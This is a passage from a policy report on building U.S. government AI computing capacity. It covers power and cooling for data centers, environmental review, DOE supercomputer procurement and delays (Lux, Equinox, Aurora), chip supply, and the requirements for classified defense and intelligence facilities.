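The ten-year figure for power lines comes from *Compute in America*, a 2025 series by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Some lines take more than twenty years. The series also cites a report that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. Both figures are from early 2025, and manufacturers may have expanded since, but Paducah's completion date of 2031 or 2032 is consistent with them. A developer that has already reserved turbines is therefore more useful to an agency than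 one with a better design but no turbines reserved.

Companies that need power quickly have used smaller generators. For example, a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, supplies the data centers that run xAI's Grok models. Opponents sued, arguing that the operation is illegal and pollutes the surrounding area. An agency that copies this approach saves years at the start, but a court could later shut off its electricity.

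An existing nuclear plant provides steady power without waiting for construction, which is why Microsoft signed a contract in 2024 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. But a running plant already has customers. In 2024 federal regulators rejected a plan to send more electricity from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania directly to an Amazon data center next door, partly over who would pay for the grid. Restarting a closed reactor adds supply, but only a few are fit to restart.

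Four small reactors ran their first tests by July 4, 2026, including units in Idaho and Utah. A first test doesn't show that a reactor can produce power steadily for years, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says he has "no confidence" in the Energy Department's oversight of the fast schedule. The Army is also considering very small reactors at nine bases, three of which (Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and Lewis-McChord) are also in the November offer, according to KXXV's *Army picks 9 bases for nuclear microreactors, including Fort Hood*. These microreactors suit a base's own backup supply much better than a training cluster, because they usually produce 20 megawatts or less and the example machine would need at least eleven of them.

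The most practical plan is to start with a grid connection or small gas units and add a larger plant later. Savannah River's plan follows this pattern, with gas first and nuclear later. The agency's first order should include only as many chips as the first source can power, because the second source will probably be late.

### When the power comes too late

OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene that would have taken the campus toward 2 gigawatts, but whose power was not due until newer chips would be on sale. Tom's Hardware cites a tenfold lower cost per token for those chips, though that is a best case.

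OpenAI said only that it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. The site kept its value, since Nvidia reportedly paid a $150 million deposit to hold the space for another tenant. OpenAI could withdraw because it had never signed the lease. An agency can't withdraw once it has bought its chips, so it should tie the chip order to a confirmed date for power and keep the option to switch to a newer model if that date changes.

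### When the wiring fails

The National Security Agency had the electricity for its data center at Bluffdale, Utah, but could not use it safely. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2013 that the $1.4 billion facility, designed for 65 megawatts, had suffered ten arc faults in 13 months. In these failures, current jumps through the air between conductors and releases enough heat to melt metal. They destroyed hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and delayed the opening by a year. According to the Journal, the builders had skipped some quality checks to save time, and government engineers and the contractors disagreed about the causes. The agency said it had dealt with the problems that came up in testing.

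The damaged equipment cost very little compared with the lost year. At $100 million a month, delaying the example machine by a year would waste $1.2 billion.

AI training is also harder on electrical systems than most computing. Because the GPUs pause together at each step, the cluster's load can swing by tens of megawatts within seconds. Batteries or capacitors can smooth the swings. Before any chips arrive, the builder should run the system at full load with banks of electric heaters, vary that load quickly, and cut the grid supply to test the backup. An agency under pressure to open on time will be tempted to shorten these tests, as Bluffdale's builders apparently shortened their checks.

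### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In a modern AI cluster, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat outside. There, a cooling tower can release the heat by evaporating water, or a dry cooler can release it by blowing air over sealed pipes.

Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. The example's computing hardware produces up to 179 megawatts of heat, so cooling towers would evaporate about 1.7 million gallons a day at full load. The towers must also use water to flush out minerals, which brings the total to about 2 million gallons a day, roughly what 7,000 American households use. Dry coolers use almost no water, but they need more land and fan power and work worst on the hottest days, when the grid is also under the most strain.

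The Army has largely made this choice for its developers. Projects at the nine bases may not draw on aquifers, must use non-drinkable water for industrial purposes, and must return or save at least as much water as they use. Dry cooling or treated wastewater will satisfy those rules. The Army also wants each large AI center's total electricity use to be no more than 1.15 times what its computers use. At that ratio, the example would draw 206 megawatts instead of 215. Meeting both the water rules and the electricity target should be fairly easy in Wisconsin but hard in a Texas summer.

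Efforts at two national laboratories may help with power and cooling, though neither is a data center project yet. In February 2026 Oak Ridge opened an institute that studies cooling and how data centers interact with the grid, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked companies about the trade-offs between cooling methods, according to FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*.

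### Environmental review on federal land

A lease of federal land is a federal action, so the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies even if a private company pays for everything. The agency can follow one of three paths:

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect. It can take weeks.
- An environmental assessment is a shorter study to find out whether the effects would be significant. The law sets a one-year limit.
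- An environmental impact statement is a full study of the effects and the alternatives. The limit is two years, though agencies can extend it.

The Energy Department told bidders in Idaho that it would use categorical exclusions liberally. That is reasonable for drilling test wells or reusing an existing building, but much riskier for a gigawatt campus with its own gas plant, because an opponent can argue in court that the project obviously has significant effects. The Supreme Court lowered that risk in 2025 when it told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases. Even so, a one-year assessment is easier to defend and adds little delay to a project that has to wait four years for turbines.

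An agency can save time more safely by reusing earlier studies. A company had already surveyed part of the Idaho land, for example, for a reactor that it later canceled. The agency can also review the data center, power plant and pipeline together, while the developer negotiates with the utility. The Army requires the NEPA review to be complete before it signs a lease, according to The National Law Review, so a slow review on an Army base delays the lease and everything that follows.

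Other steps are harder to shorten. The agency may have to consult on historic sites and endangered species, and a gas plant needs an air permit, usually from the state. Contaminated land adds another step. The Energy Department offered Paducah partly under the Hall Amendment, a 1993 law that lets it lease property at sites it is closing. For the most polluted sites, the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to agree that the lease is safe. Cleanup at Paducah will cost about $17 billion and continue until about 2065, so tenants will work beside it for as long as they are there.

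### Local opposition and the limits of federal land

Voters turned against data centers in 2026. On November 3, ten states had 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited by Political Wire, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported. Opponents complain mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The worry about bills has some basis. A study for the state of Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, found that residents could pay $14 to $37 more a month for electricity by 2040.

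Building on federal land avoids part of this opposition. Local zoning generally can't stop a federal agency from building on its own property, and some of the nine Army bases are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which also limits state and local regulation of private tenants. The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year bans on data centers, but Pounds notes that the bans don't apply even in the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own planning rules.

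The protection mostly ends at the site's boundary. Kentucky's utility regulator can reject Paducah's power contract, and Idaho's water law governs what a developer there can buy. Portsmouth needs a new 765-kilovolt line across other people's property, so AEP is preparing to consult landowners about the route, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. Residents can also appeal to Congress, where a House provision already threatens the Army's leases. The Army requires data center bidders to assess likely opposition and explain how they would respond to it.

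Developers mainly address concerns about cost by offering to pay for their own power. More than 200 organizations have signed the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, including NextEra and the cooperative that would supply Paducah. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring customers of 100 megawatts or more to pay for their own power. A pledge can't bind a regulator or guarantee that bills stay flat, so an agency should write the same terms into the lease.

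In June 2026 the Justice Department also made a national security argument when it asked a court to dismiss the lawsuit over the Southaven power plant. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) describes a supporting statement from Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's AI chief, who wrote that losing the plant would limit xAI's ability to train new versions of Grok for the military. He added that users of the Maven targeting system process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. But by the earlier estimate for 10,000 analysts, about 40 GPUs could serve that many tokens, and they would need less than a tenth of a megawatt. The government's case for the plant therefore depends on training future models, and a court would have to weigh that against the pollution the plant's neighbors say they are breathing now.

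## Buying and installing the machines on schedule

The Department of Energy's laboratories have usually taken about five years to buy a machine and bring it into full use, counting from the request for proposals. In October 2025 the department announced a faster process that it expected to take months. Lux, the first machine delivered this way, opened to scientists on November 16, 2026. That was more than six months later than the department had expected, but still faster than the usual five years.

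### The traditional procedure

The steps below use Oak Ridge's Frontier as the main example.

1. Requirements. The laboratory works out what its scientists need, and the department reviews the scope, cost and schedule at formal checkpoints called critical decisions. This often takes a year or two before any company can bid.
2. Request for proposals. The laboratory publishes the speed it wants on a set of real scientific programs, with limits on price and power. The request that led to Frontier came out in April 2018, and the department announced the winners, Cray and AMD, in May 2019.
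3. Joint design. The department pays the vendor for engineering that the vendor would not do for its other customers. This takes two to three years.
4. Early hardware. The vendor sends a few servers so that programmers can adapt their software. Los Alamos expected its first test server for two new machines in the summer of 2026, according to NNSA (2026), a year or more before the machines themselves.
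5. Installation. This takes a few months if the parts arrive on time. Frontier's cabinets arrived in the second half of 2021.
6. Acceptance tests. The laboratory checks that every function works, that the machine reaches the promised speed, and that it stays up under a realistic load. The vendor typically gets a large part of its money only when the machine passes.
7. Opening to users. A small group goes first. Frontier opened fully in April 2023, five years after the request.

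Acceptance can be slow because a machine with thousands of GPUs breaks often. In October 2022, about four months after Frontier first topped the world ranking, its program director, Justin Whitt, told the trade site InsideHPC that failures came hours apart. AI clusters have the same problem. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. A LINPACK run lasts only hours and would not reveal the problem, so an agency buying a training machine should make the vendor complete a real training run across all the chips, with a limit on the time lost to each failure.

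### Five years against yearly chips

Nvidia released a new generation of AI chips about every two years until 2024, when it moved to a yearly schedule. A purchase that takes five years now spans about five generations. Laboratories avoid receiving old chips by ordering ones that do not exist yet. Frontier's GPU, AMD's MI250X, went on sale in November 2021, just as Oak Ridge was installing the machine. Ordering this early works well only if the vendor keeps to its schedule, and it went very badly for Argonne's Aurora when the vendor did not.

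Lockwood asks what Oak Ridge gained from the extra time. It could have set a 2020 deadline for Frontier and given scientists a smaller machine two years earlier. Or it could have started in 2020, ordered chips that were already well defined, and avoided some of the risk and contract changes. He concedes that moving faster costs more per unit of performance. AI companies accept that cost because they expect the earlier start to be worth more.

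The department responds that joint design improves the chips themselves. *Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR)*, a presentation by the acting head of the Office of Science's computing program (Finkel, 2026), credits Oak Ridge's Titan project with making GPUs viable for scientific computing and links Summit to Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that made GPUs so good at AI. Lockwood concludes that Summit had no bearing on tensor cores, because its launch press release did not mention them. A press release is weak evidence of what engineers discussed years earlier, but he is probably right about who influences chip design now. The scientific version of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform provides 5 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic from up to 144 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026), or about 35 teraflops each, which is less than half the figure for the AMD chips in Lux. Nvidia's largest customers build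 AI models and have little use for more 64-bit arithmetic.

Joint design may still work with a smaller vendor. AMD's MI430X, the chip for Oak Ridge's next big machine, has native 64-bit arithmetic for precise simulation. An agency that mainly wants to train AI models has less need for such a chip, and so less reason to spend years designing one.

### The faster route of October 2025

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) covers Lux and Discovery, which the department is acquiring in different ways. Discovery is a traditional procurement. Oak Ridge asked for proposals in mid-2024, and HPE will deliver the machine in 2028. For Lux, the department expected its cost-sharing deal with AMD to cut the time to set up a machine "from years to months".

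Skipping joint design saved the most time. Lux uses servers from HPE's commercial ProLiant line, standard Ethernet links, and a GPU that AMD had launched in June 2025. Discovery, by contrast, will have HPE's new GX5000 cabinets and a new storage system, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*. Lux also went into an existing computing center and used Frontier's storage.

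The partners also seem to have skipped an open competition for Lux. The announcement calls Discovery "part of a competitive procurement process" but mentions no competition for Lux. The next day, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) introduced Equinox and Solstice, two machines for Argonne, and also mentioned no competition.

The fast route gave scientists chips no newer than the traditional procedure did. Lux, which uses the MI355X, and Frontier, which uses the MI250X, each reached users about 17 months after AMD launched the chip. But the fast route let the department see the finished chip before committing to it, which removes the largest risk in the traditional procedure. Lux is also a much smaller machine, with a LINPACK score of 221 petaflops, about a sixth of Frontier's.

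### Objections on competition and transparency

Because the department held no competition, outsiders cannot tell whether it got a good price. AMD and Nvidia each received a deal, so neither had much reason to complain. Smaller chip companies such as Cerebras, which already does research with one of the department's laboratories, had no public chance to offer something better.

Rivals also have little legal recourse. The contractor that runs a laboratory does most of the buying, and it must generally seek competition or justify not doing so. But the Government Accountability Office, which hears most protests about federal contracts, normally refuses to hear those about a contractor's own purchases. That policy protects a machine from the kind of dispute that ended the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, but it removes a check on favoritism. The department could answer most of the objection by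 publishing why it chose each partner, what each side contributes, and how they value the shared computing time.

In his notes on Solstice, Lockwood found it unclear who would pay for the machine, where it would go, and exactly what research it was for. Argonne has since said that Solstice will be on its campus, and its July request for ideas points to private financing. Argonne has not published a date for the machine.

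The announced speeds also deserve checking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives Equinox and Solstice a combined 2,200 exaflops with 4-bit numbers. That is 20 petaflops for each of their 110,000 GPUs, a speed a B200 reaches only with sparsity. Ordinary work, which doesn't use sparsity, would run at about half that speed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a promise that Lux would deliver three times El Capitan's AI performance, which it put at 16.7 exaflops. Lux's theoretical peak is 1.2 times that figure with 8-bit numbers and 2.4 times with 4-bit numbers. Even these ratios overstate Lux's advantage, because El Capitan's figure is a measured result.

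### The machines and their dates

In the table, "funded" means the department has chosen a vendor and is paying for the project from a program's regular budget. Congress still has to provide the money for later years.

| Machine and laboratory | Vendors and chips | Size | Date promised | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD and HPE; MI355X | More than 4,000 GPUs | Early 2026 | Operating since November 16 |
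| Discovery, Oak Ridge | HPE and AMD; MI430X | Not published | Delivery in 2028 | Funded, not delivered |
| Equinox, Argonne | Oracle and Nvidia; Blackwell | 10,000 GPUs | First half of 2026 | Proposed; missed its date |
| Solstice, Argonne | Oracle and Nvidia; Blackwell | 100,000 GPUs, 200 megawatts | None | Proposed |
| Doudna, Lawrence Berkeley | Dell and Nvidia; Vera Rubin | Not published | Mid-2027 | Funded, not operating |
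| Mission, Los Alamos | HPE and Nvidia; Vera Rubin | Not published | 2027 | Funded, not operating |
| Vision, Los Alamos | HPE and Nvidia; Vera Rubin | Not published | 2028 | Funded, not operating |

Lux opened in the middle of November 2026, almost 13 months after it was announced. In October 2025 the partners had promised it for early 2026, or within six months, which meant late April. In July 2026, 北村 (2026), in *AMD、次世代スーパーコンピューターでGenesis Missionを推進*, reported for the Japanese site ASCII that AMD now expected research use to begin in October. The partners do not appear to have explained the delay. The plan also changed in one detail. Oak Ridge's original announcement said Lux would rely on Oracle's cloud infrastructure, but the current description from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the machine, does not mention Oracle.

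Equinox is further behind schedule. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that delivery was planned for the first half of 2026, and the department said that construction would begin immediately. In mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory still described the machine as "in the planning stages", and no delivery appears to have been announced since. Equinox could technically still meet the department's looser target of "2026" if the hardware arrives in the next few weeks, but users would then have to wait for installation and tests.

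Money may be part of the reason, since neither chamber of Congress agreed to the $1.2 billion request that would have supported Equinox. As a sensible hedge, the department had arranged for Oracle to provide scientists with computing time on the company's own Nvidia chips from the start.

Doudna, which was due in 2026 when the department announced it in May 2025, has also been delayed. The department therefore expected three new machines in 2026, and one is running.

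Machines also take time to enter full use after delivery. Frontier reached full use about a year and a half after its first cabinets arrived. At that pace, Discovery would open fully around the end of 2029 if it were delivered in mid-2028.

### The supply of chips and memory

Nvidia supplies the GPUs for five of the department's seven machines, and AMD supplies them for the other two. Having two vendors gives the laboratories some bargaining power and protects them if one company's design fails. It gives them much less protection against a shortage, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced chips for both companies.

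Lux and Solstice also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. SK Hynix told investors in October 2025, the same week the department announced its new machines, that it had already sold its entire 2026 output. Lux contains about 1.1 petabytes of this memory. Solstice would need about 18 petabytes if it used B200s, so whoever builds it will have to reserve memory along with the GPUs.

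When chips are scarce, vendors decide who gets them first, and large customers that commit years ahead have an advantage. In the month that the department announced Lux, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs, several hundred times what Lux uses. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in 2024 that the company tries not to allocate chips to a data center that isn't ready for them. A laboratory with a finished hall and a live power connection can therefore get chips before a bigger buyer that is still building.

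Lockwood suggests that the department buy jointly with others who have similar needs, as the laboratories did for Summit and its sister machines. A joint order would help most with features that AI companies don't want, such as 64-bit arithmetic. It would help less with allocation, because even together, the laboratories are small customers.

A partnership gives the vendor a stake in the machine, and so a reason to find chips for it. AMD wanted a showcase at Oak Ridge, and 4,000 GPUs is a small number for AMD. A 100,000-GPU machine is harder for Nvidia to justify, because it could sell each of those chips elsewhere at full price.

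### Whether a priority rating would help

A defense priority rating can move an order up the queue, within limits. The company that receives the order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A rating would probably work for an order the size of Equinox, because Nvidia could divert 10,000 GPUs without much trouble.

The rating is weaker further up the supply chain. American law doesn't bind a memory factory in South Korea or a chip factory in Taiwan, so the agency can't force them to cooperate, though they might choose to. A rating therefore changes who gets the finished chips but does little to increase the supply. For an order as large as the Pentagon's AI Arsenal, many of those chips would otherwise have gone to American AI companies.

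Ratings are for approved national defense programs, which include nuclear weapons work. The department has a strong case for using one for Mission, which Los Alamos wants for that work, but it would have to argue that Equinox and Solstice qualify, because they are for open science. An agency also may not use a rating to get more chips than it needs, or to get them earlier than it needs them, so a rated order will be hard to justify before the building is ready.

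### Aurora, the worked case of delay

Argonne's Aurora was the department's worst recent delay. It opened about six years after its first planned date.

| Date | What happened | Date then promised |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Argonne orders a 180-petaflop machine from Intel and Cray for about $200 million, with a future Intel processor, Knights Hill | 2018 |
| 2017 | Intel cancels Knights Hill, and the department replans Aurora as an exascale machine | 2021 |
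| March 2019 | The department announces a new contract, worth over $500 million, with Intel's first large GPU for data centers | 2021 |
| July 2020 | Intel discloses that its new manufacturing process is about a year behind its plan | 2022 |
| June 2023 | Intel and HPE, which had bought Cray, finish installing 63,744 GPUs | – |
| May 2024 | Aurora reaches 1.01 exaflops on LINPACK | – |
| January 2025 | Aurora opens to researchers | – |

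Aurora was late mainly because Argonne twice ordered a chip that Intel had not yet made and that depended on a factory process Intel had not yet mastered. The second design was also very ambitious. Each GPU, later named Ponte Vecchio, combined more than 40 pieces of silicon made by several processes, some of them at TSMC. Argonne also depended on Intel for Aurora's main processors, which were late too.

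Argonne stayed with Intel because the department wanted its laboratories to use different designs, so that one failure would not stop them all. This worked for the department as a whole, because Frontier, which uses AMD's chips, reached exascale two years before Aurora did. The delay mostly hurt the scientists who had prepared their software for Aurora, though the machine they got has 11 times the peak speed of the one Argonne first ordered.

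The finished Aurora is also less efficient than Frontier. Finkel gives Aurora 1.01 exaflops for 39 megawatts and Frontier 1.35 exaflops for 29 megawatts, so Frontier does about 80% more computation per megawatt. Intel canceled the planned successor to Aurora's GPU in March 2023, three months before the installation was complete, so programmers who tuned their software for this GPU now have no newer version to move it to.

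Several warnings were public well before the department admitted each delay:

- Intel had been struggling with the manufacturing process for Knights Hill since about 2015, and kept postponing the other products that needed it.
- In May 2017 the department's budget request described a shift to a new architecture for Argonne, months before officials explained what had happened to the 2018 machine.
- In 2021, the year Aurora was due, Argonne ordered a smaller machine called Polaris, with Nvidia GPUs, to keep its users busy.
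- Late that year Intel told investors to expect a charge of about $300 million in its federal business, which the trade press connected to Aurora.
- Programmers got a test system with the final chips only in late 2022.

The last of these is the easiest for outsiders to check. If nobody has run a program on a machine's actual chips a year before its planned opening, it will almost certainly open late.

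### Signs to watch now

Doudna, Mission and Vision all depend on delivery of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, as does Blue Lion, a German supercomputer due in 2027. The risk is lower than it was for Aurora because Nvidia is making the platform for the whole industry and has a strong incentive to deliver it. But a problem with the platform would delay three of the department's machines together, and the laboratories would compete with far larger customers for the first shipments.

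For each machine, some events should happen well before the promised date.

- Doudna: Finkel's timeline includes an early-access system called Cech. For a mid-2027 opening, scientists should be running programs on Vera Rubin chips by about now. The timeline also extends the life of Perlmutter, the machine Doudna will replace. This is sensible insurance, but a second extension would be a bad sign.
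- Mission and Vision: the test server due in the summer of 2026 contains Nvidia's new central processor. Los Alamos will also need early GPUs, and for a 2027 deployment they should arrive in the first months of that year.
- Discovery: AMD should be shipping the MI430X to other customers by late 2027. If Oak Ridge is to be the first large user of the chip, it should expect to find the faults itself.
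- Equinox: the next evidence should be photographs of cabinets at Argonne or an invitation to early users. Another announcement of a partnership would not count.
- Solstice: it needs an investor, a power date and a chip order, in that order. The plan still specifies Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is already replacing. If Solstice started up in 2028 with the chips named in 2025, it would be at least two generations behind on its first day, so a change of chip would be good news even if it came with a later date.

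Readers who compare the dates in successive official announcements will often notice a delay before the Department of Energy acknowledges it. For Lux, "early 2026" became "October". For Equinox, the department first expected delivery in 2026, but by the middle of that year Argonne National Laboratory's description gave no date.

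## Building for classified work in defense and intelligence

Even if a computer arrives on time, it can't process classified information until officials have approved its room, its network and the people who maintain it. When the CIA and NSA ran short of chips in May 2026, companies were already running large numbers of the same chips on other networks.

### What classification changes in a data center

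The government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release would cause. It also divides information about intelligence sources and methods into compartments, and a Top Secret clearance alone doesn't give anyone access to a compartment. Agencies may process this compartmented information only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF).

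Before construction of a SCIF starts, an accrediting official approves a security plan that covers the walls, doors, alarms and builders. The official inspects the finished building before accrediting it. The rules suit offices better than AI halls. For example, builders normally have to put bars across any opening larger than 96 square inches in the outer wall, and an AI hall needs many large openings for air and cooling pipes.

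The network inside is cut off from the internet, so staff bring in software, security patches and new model weights through a controlled transfer point, where they scan and approve each file. Traffic between classified sites passes through NSA-certified encryption equipment, which makes it hard to spread a training run over several sites. The corrections to a trillion-weight model take up about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending them once over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 160 seconds, while a large cluster on one campus can finish a training step in well under a minute.

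Computers also give off faint radio signals that a spy might read. Builders can limit these signals by lining rooms with metal, filtering the power lines and putting nonconducting sections in metal pipes. Distance also weakens the signals, so a hall in the middle of a large guarded base may need little shielding.

Everyone with unescorted access needs a clearance, including the vendor's repair crews, and a new Top Secret clearance often takes more than six months. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) lists employees' nationality among the standards for Amazon's government sites. Repairs also cost more, because a drive that has held classified data can't go back to the manufacturer under warranty and the agency has to destroy it.

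Hardware vetting is the most disputed requirement. The House's fiscal 2027 defense bill would ban Chinese-built components from data centers on military bases, which threatens the Army's leases. According to Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026), the Army called the ban an "unworkable standard" that would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital. The objection is plausible if the ban covers every part, since a pipe fitting can't leak data the way a network card might. A narrower law that takes effect in December 2027 restricts federal purchases of electronics containing chips from certain Chinese makers, so an agency ordering a machine for 2028 should already be checking where its memory comes from.

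Agencies don't appear to have published how much these requirements add to the cost of a large AI data center. The figures below are rough estimates for the 215-megawatt example, which costs $6 billion to $11 billion in total.

| Requirement | Added cost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF construction and accreditation | $100 million to $300 million | 3 to 12 months, or less if the accrediting official is involved from the start |
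| Isolated network | Tens of millions of dollars | Days to weeks for each software update |
| Shielding | Almost nothing to $100 million | Little if planned, many months if added later |
| Cleared staff | $10 million to $20 million a year in higher pay | 6 to 12 months for each hire without a clearance |
| Vetted hardware | A few percent on the affected parts | Months if only one approved supplier exists |

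Construction accounts for less than a tenth of the total cost. Delay is more expensive, since leaving the chips idle for six months would waste about $600 million. An agency can reduce that loss by using the machine for unclassified work while it waits. Lawrence Livermore ran open science on El Capitan before moving it to a classified network in 2025. Moving a machine back to unclassified work is much harder, because the agency would have to wipe or replace every part that had stored classified data.

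### The Pentagon's impact levels

The Department of Defense grades cloud services by impact level, with higher numbers for more sensitive information. Years ago, it dropped levels 1 and 3.

| Level | What the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified material of low sensitivity |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-controlled records |
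| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including data from national security systems |
| 6 | Information classified up to Secret |
| 7 | Top Secret and compartmented information (a common label, although the department's cloud security guide stops at 6) |

In May 2026 the department had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at levels 6 and 7. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Before it can be used, each system also needs an authorization to operate, in which an official formally accepts its security risks. In DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, named these authorizations and a lack of computing capacity as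 obstacles to running larger models on classified networks.

Removing a model is also slow. The department had ordered Anthropic's products removed by early September. On September 10, Emil Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

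A customer can save time by renting space that is already approved. Amazon now offers defense contractors a Secret-level cloud that it says cuts setup from months to days, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). Contractors still need their own secure room to connect from.

Nuclear weapons information has a separate legal category, Restricted Data, with its own access rules. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data that it set up with Amazon. Amazon describes it as the first cloud authorized across the agency for such material. It will host the agency's first Genesis Mission work.

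### The Pentagon's three tiers

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) described the AI Arsenal's three tiers to a House subcommittee in May. The table adds what each tier could do, assuming B200 GPUs that use 2.15 kilowatts each, including cooling, and run at 35% utilization.

| Tier | Power | GPUs | FLOP in a 100-day run | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 100 MW or more | 46,500 | 3.2 × 10^26 | Training the largest models on classified data |
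| Regional | 10 MW or more | 4,650 | 3.2 × 10^25 | Fine-tuning models and serving them to commands and agencies |
| Tactical | Up to 1 MW | Up to 465 | Not planned | Running models in the field |

Even the smallest national center could train a dense trillion-parameter model, since a 100-day run would provide more than twice the operations needed. But the center would have only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, so it would have to be many times larger to count as frontier-scale.

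A regional center could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months, but only if it stopped serving its users. It is much better suited to fine-tuning. Stanley's examples are fine-tuning models to recognize military equipment in the Pacific and to understand local dialects in intercepts from the Middle East.

The tactical units would only run finished models. A one-megawatt container can hold several copies of a very large model, while a backpack unit can hold only a small model. Fuel is the main constraint in the field, since a diesel generator producing one megawatt burns about 1,700 gallons a day. A few such units already exist. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the company Armada has put one on a Navy ship, where it processes drone data and sends back only short summaries. The rest of the plan is still a proposal, and Congress has not funded the $46.0 billion request for it.

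The Department of War has described the location of its "strategic training core" in two ways. Its budget overview links the core to regional centers inside and outside the continental United States, near the combatant commands that direct operations in each part of the world. Stanley put training in the national centers, next to power plants on bases. His version came later and makes more sense, because a training site abroad would put the most valuable model weights closer to an enemy.

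The budget documents that DefenseScoop quoted also call for the centers to be "hardened". Hardening usually means protection against explosions, break-ins and power cuts, and sometimes against an electromagnetic pulse. Iranian drones reportedly struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March, and a regional center there would face the same threat.

Using several sites makes the system harder to destroy but worse at training. The 490,000 or so GPUs that $29.5 billion might buy would fill ten national centers of the minimum size. Divided that way, they could not easily be used to train one model, because the encrypted links between sites are too slow for ordinary training. If the Pentagon wants to train models near the frontier, it should build one large national center and spread inference across the others.

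Inference alone would not fill the national centers. Maven has over 50,000 users and handles nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. Stanley wants to extend such tools to more than three million people, who would need about 120 billion tokens a day at the same use per person. By the earlier estimate for analysts, 2,400 GPUs could handle that load, or about half of one regional center. Even if larger models and more active software agents multiplied the demand by ten, one national center would be enough. Stanley is probably right that computing is a bottleneck today, but the shortage is in up-to-date chips installed in rooms approved for classified work, and a modest purchase could relieve much of it.

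Stanley doesn't want to wait three to five years for new buildings, so the department will use existing commercial capacity while it builds. One possible source is a partnership between the contractor Leidos and the cloud company CoreWeave. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions* reports that they offer training and fine-tuning in SCIF-accredited data centers. If the Pentagon contracted for training there, it would also learn how much of the commercial design it can keep under the security rules before committing to a design of its own.

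### What is public about the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies have rented classified computing for more than a decade. In 2013 the trade press reported that the CIA had hired Amazon to build it a private cloud for $600 million over ten years (ITPro, *AWS building secret government cloud for CIA, claims report*). Amazon opened its first Top Secret region, a group of data centers that it runs as one service, in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017, and it had added a second region at each level by 2025. In 2020 the CIA signed a broader set of contracts with Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, so the agencies no longer depend on a single cloud company.

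In 2026 Amazon offered the agencies up to $1 billion in credits, through October 2030, for moving more of their older systems to its cloud. The credits make moving cheaper but also make it harder to leave Amazon's cloud later. Amazon says CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the CIA would use them. The credits don't appear in the prepared text of his June 30 speech at Amazon's conference, though he may have added the remark on stage.

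In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) acknowledged that buying a new technology for the whole CIA had taken up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. At that pace, with new chips released every year, a chip would be almost three generations old before anyone could use it. The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. Ratcliffe did not specify whether the six months include the security assessment, which could take longer than the purchase for a new cluster.

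Congress publishes its instructions to the intelligence agencies but not their spending amounts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* accompanies a law whose spending schedule is classified but legally binding. Section 6602, in the public part of the law, provides for chief AI officers and requires agencies to share reusable AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*.

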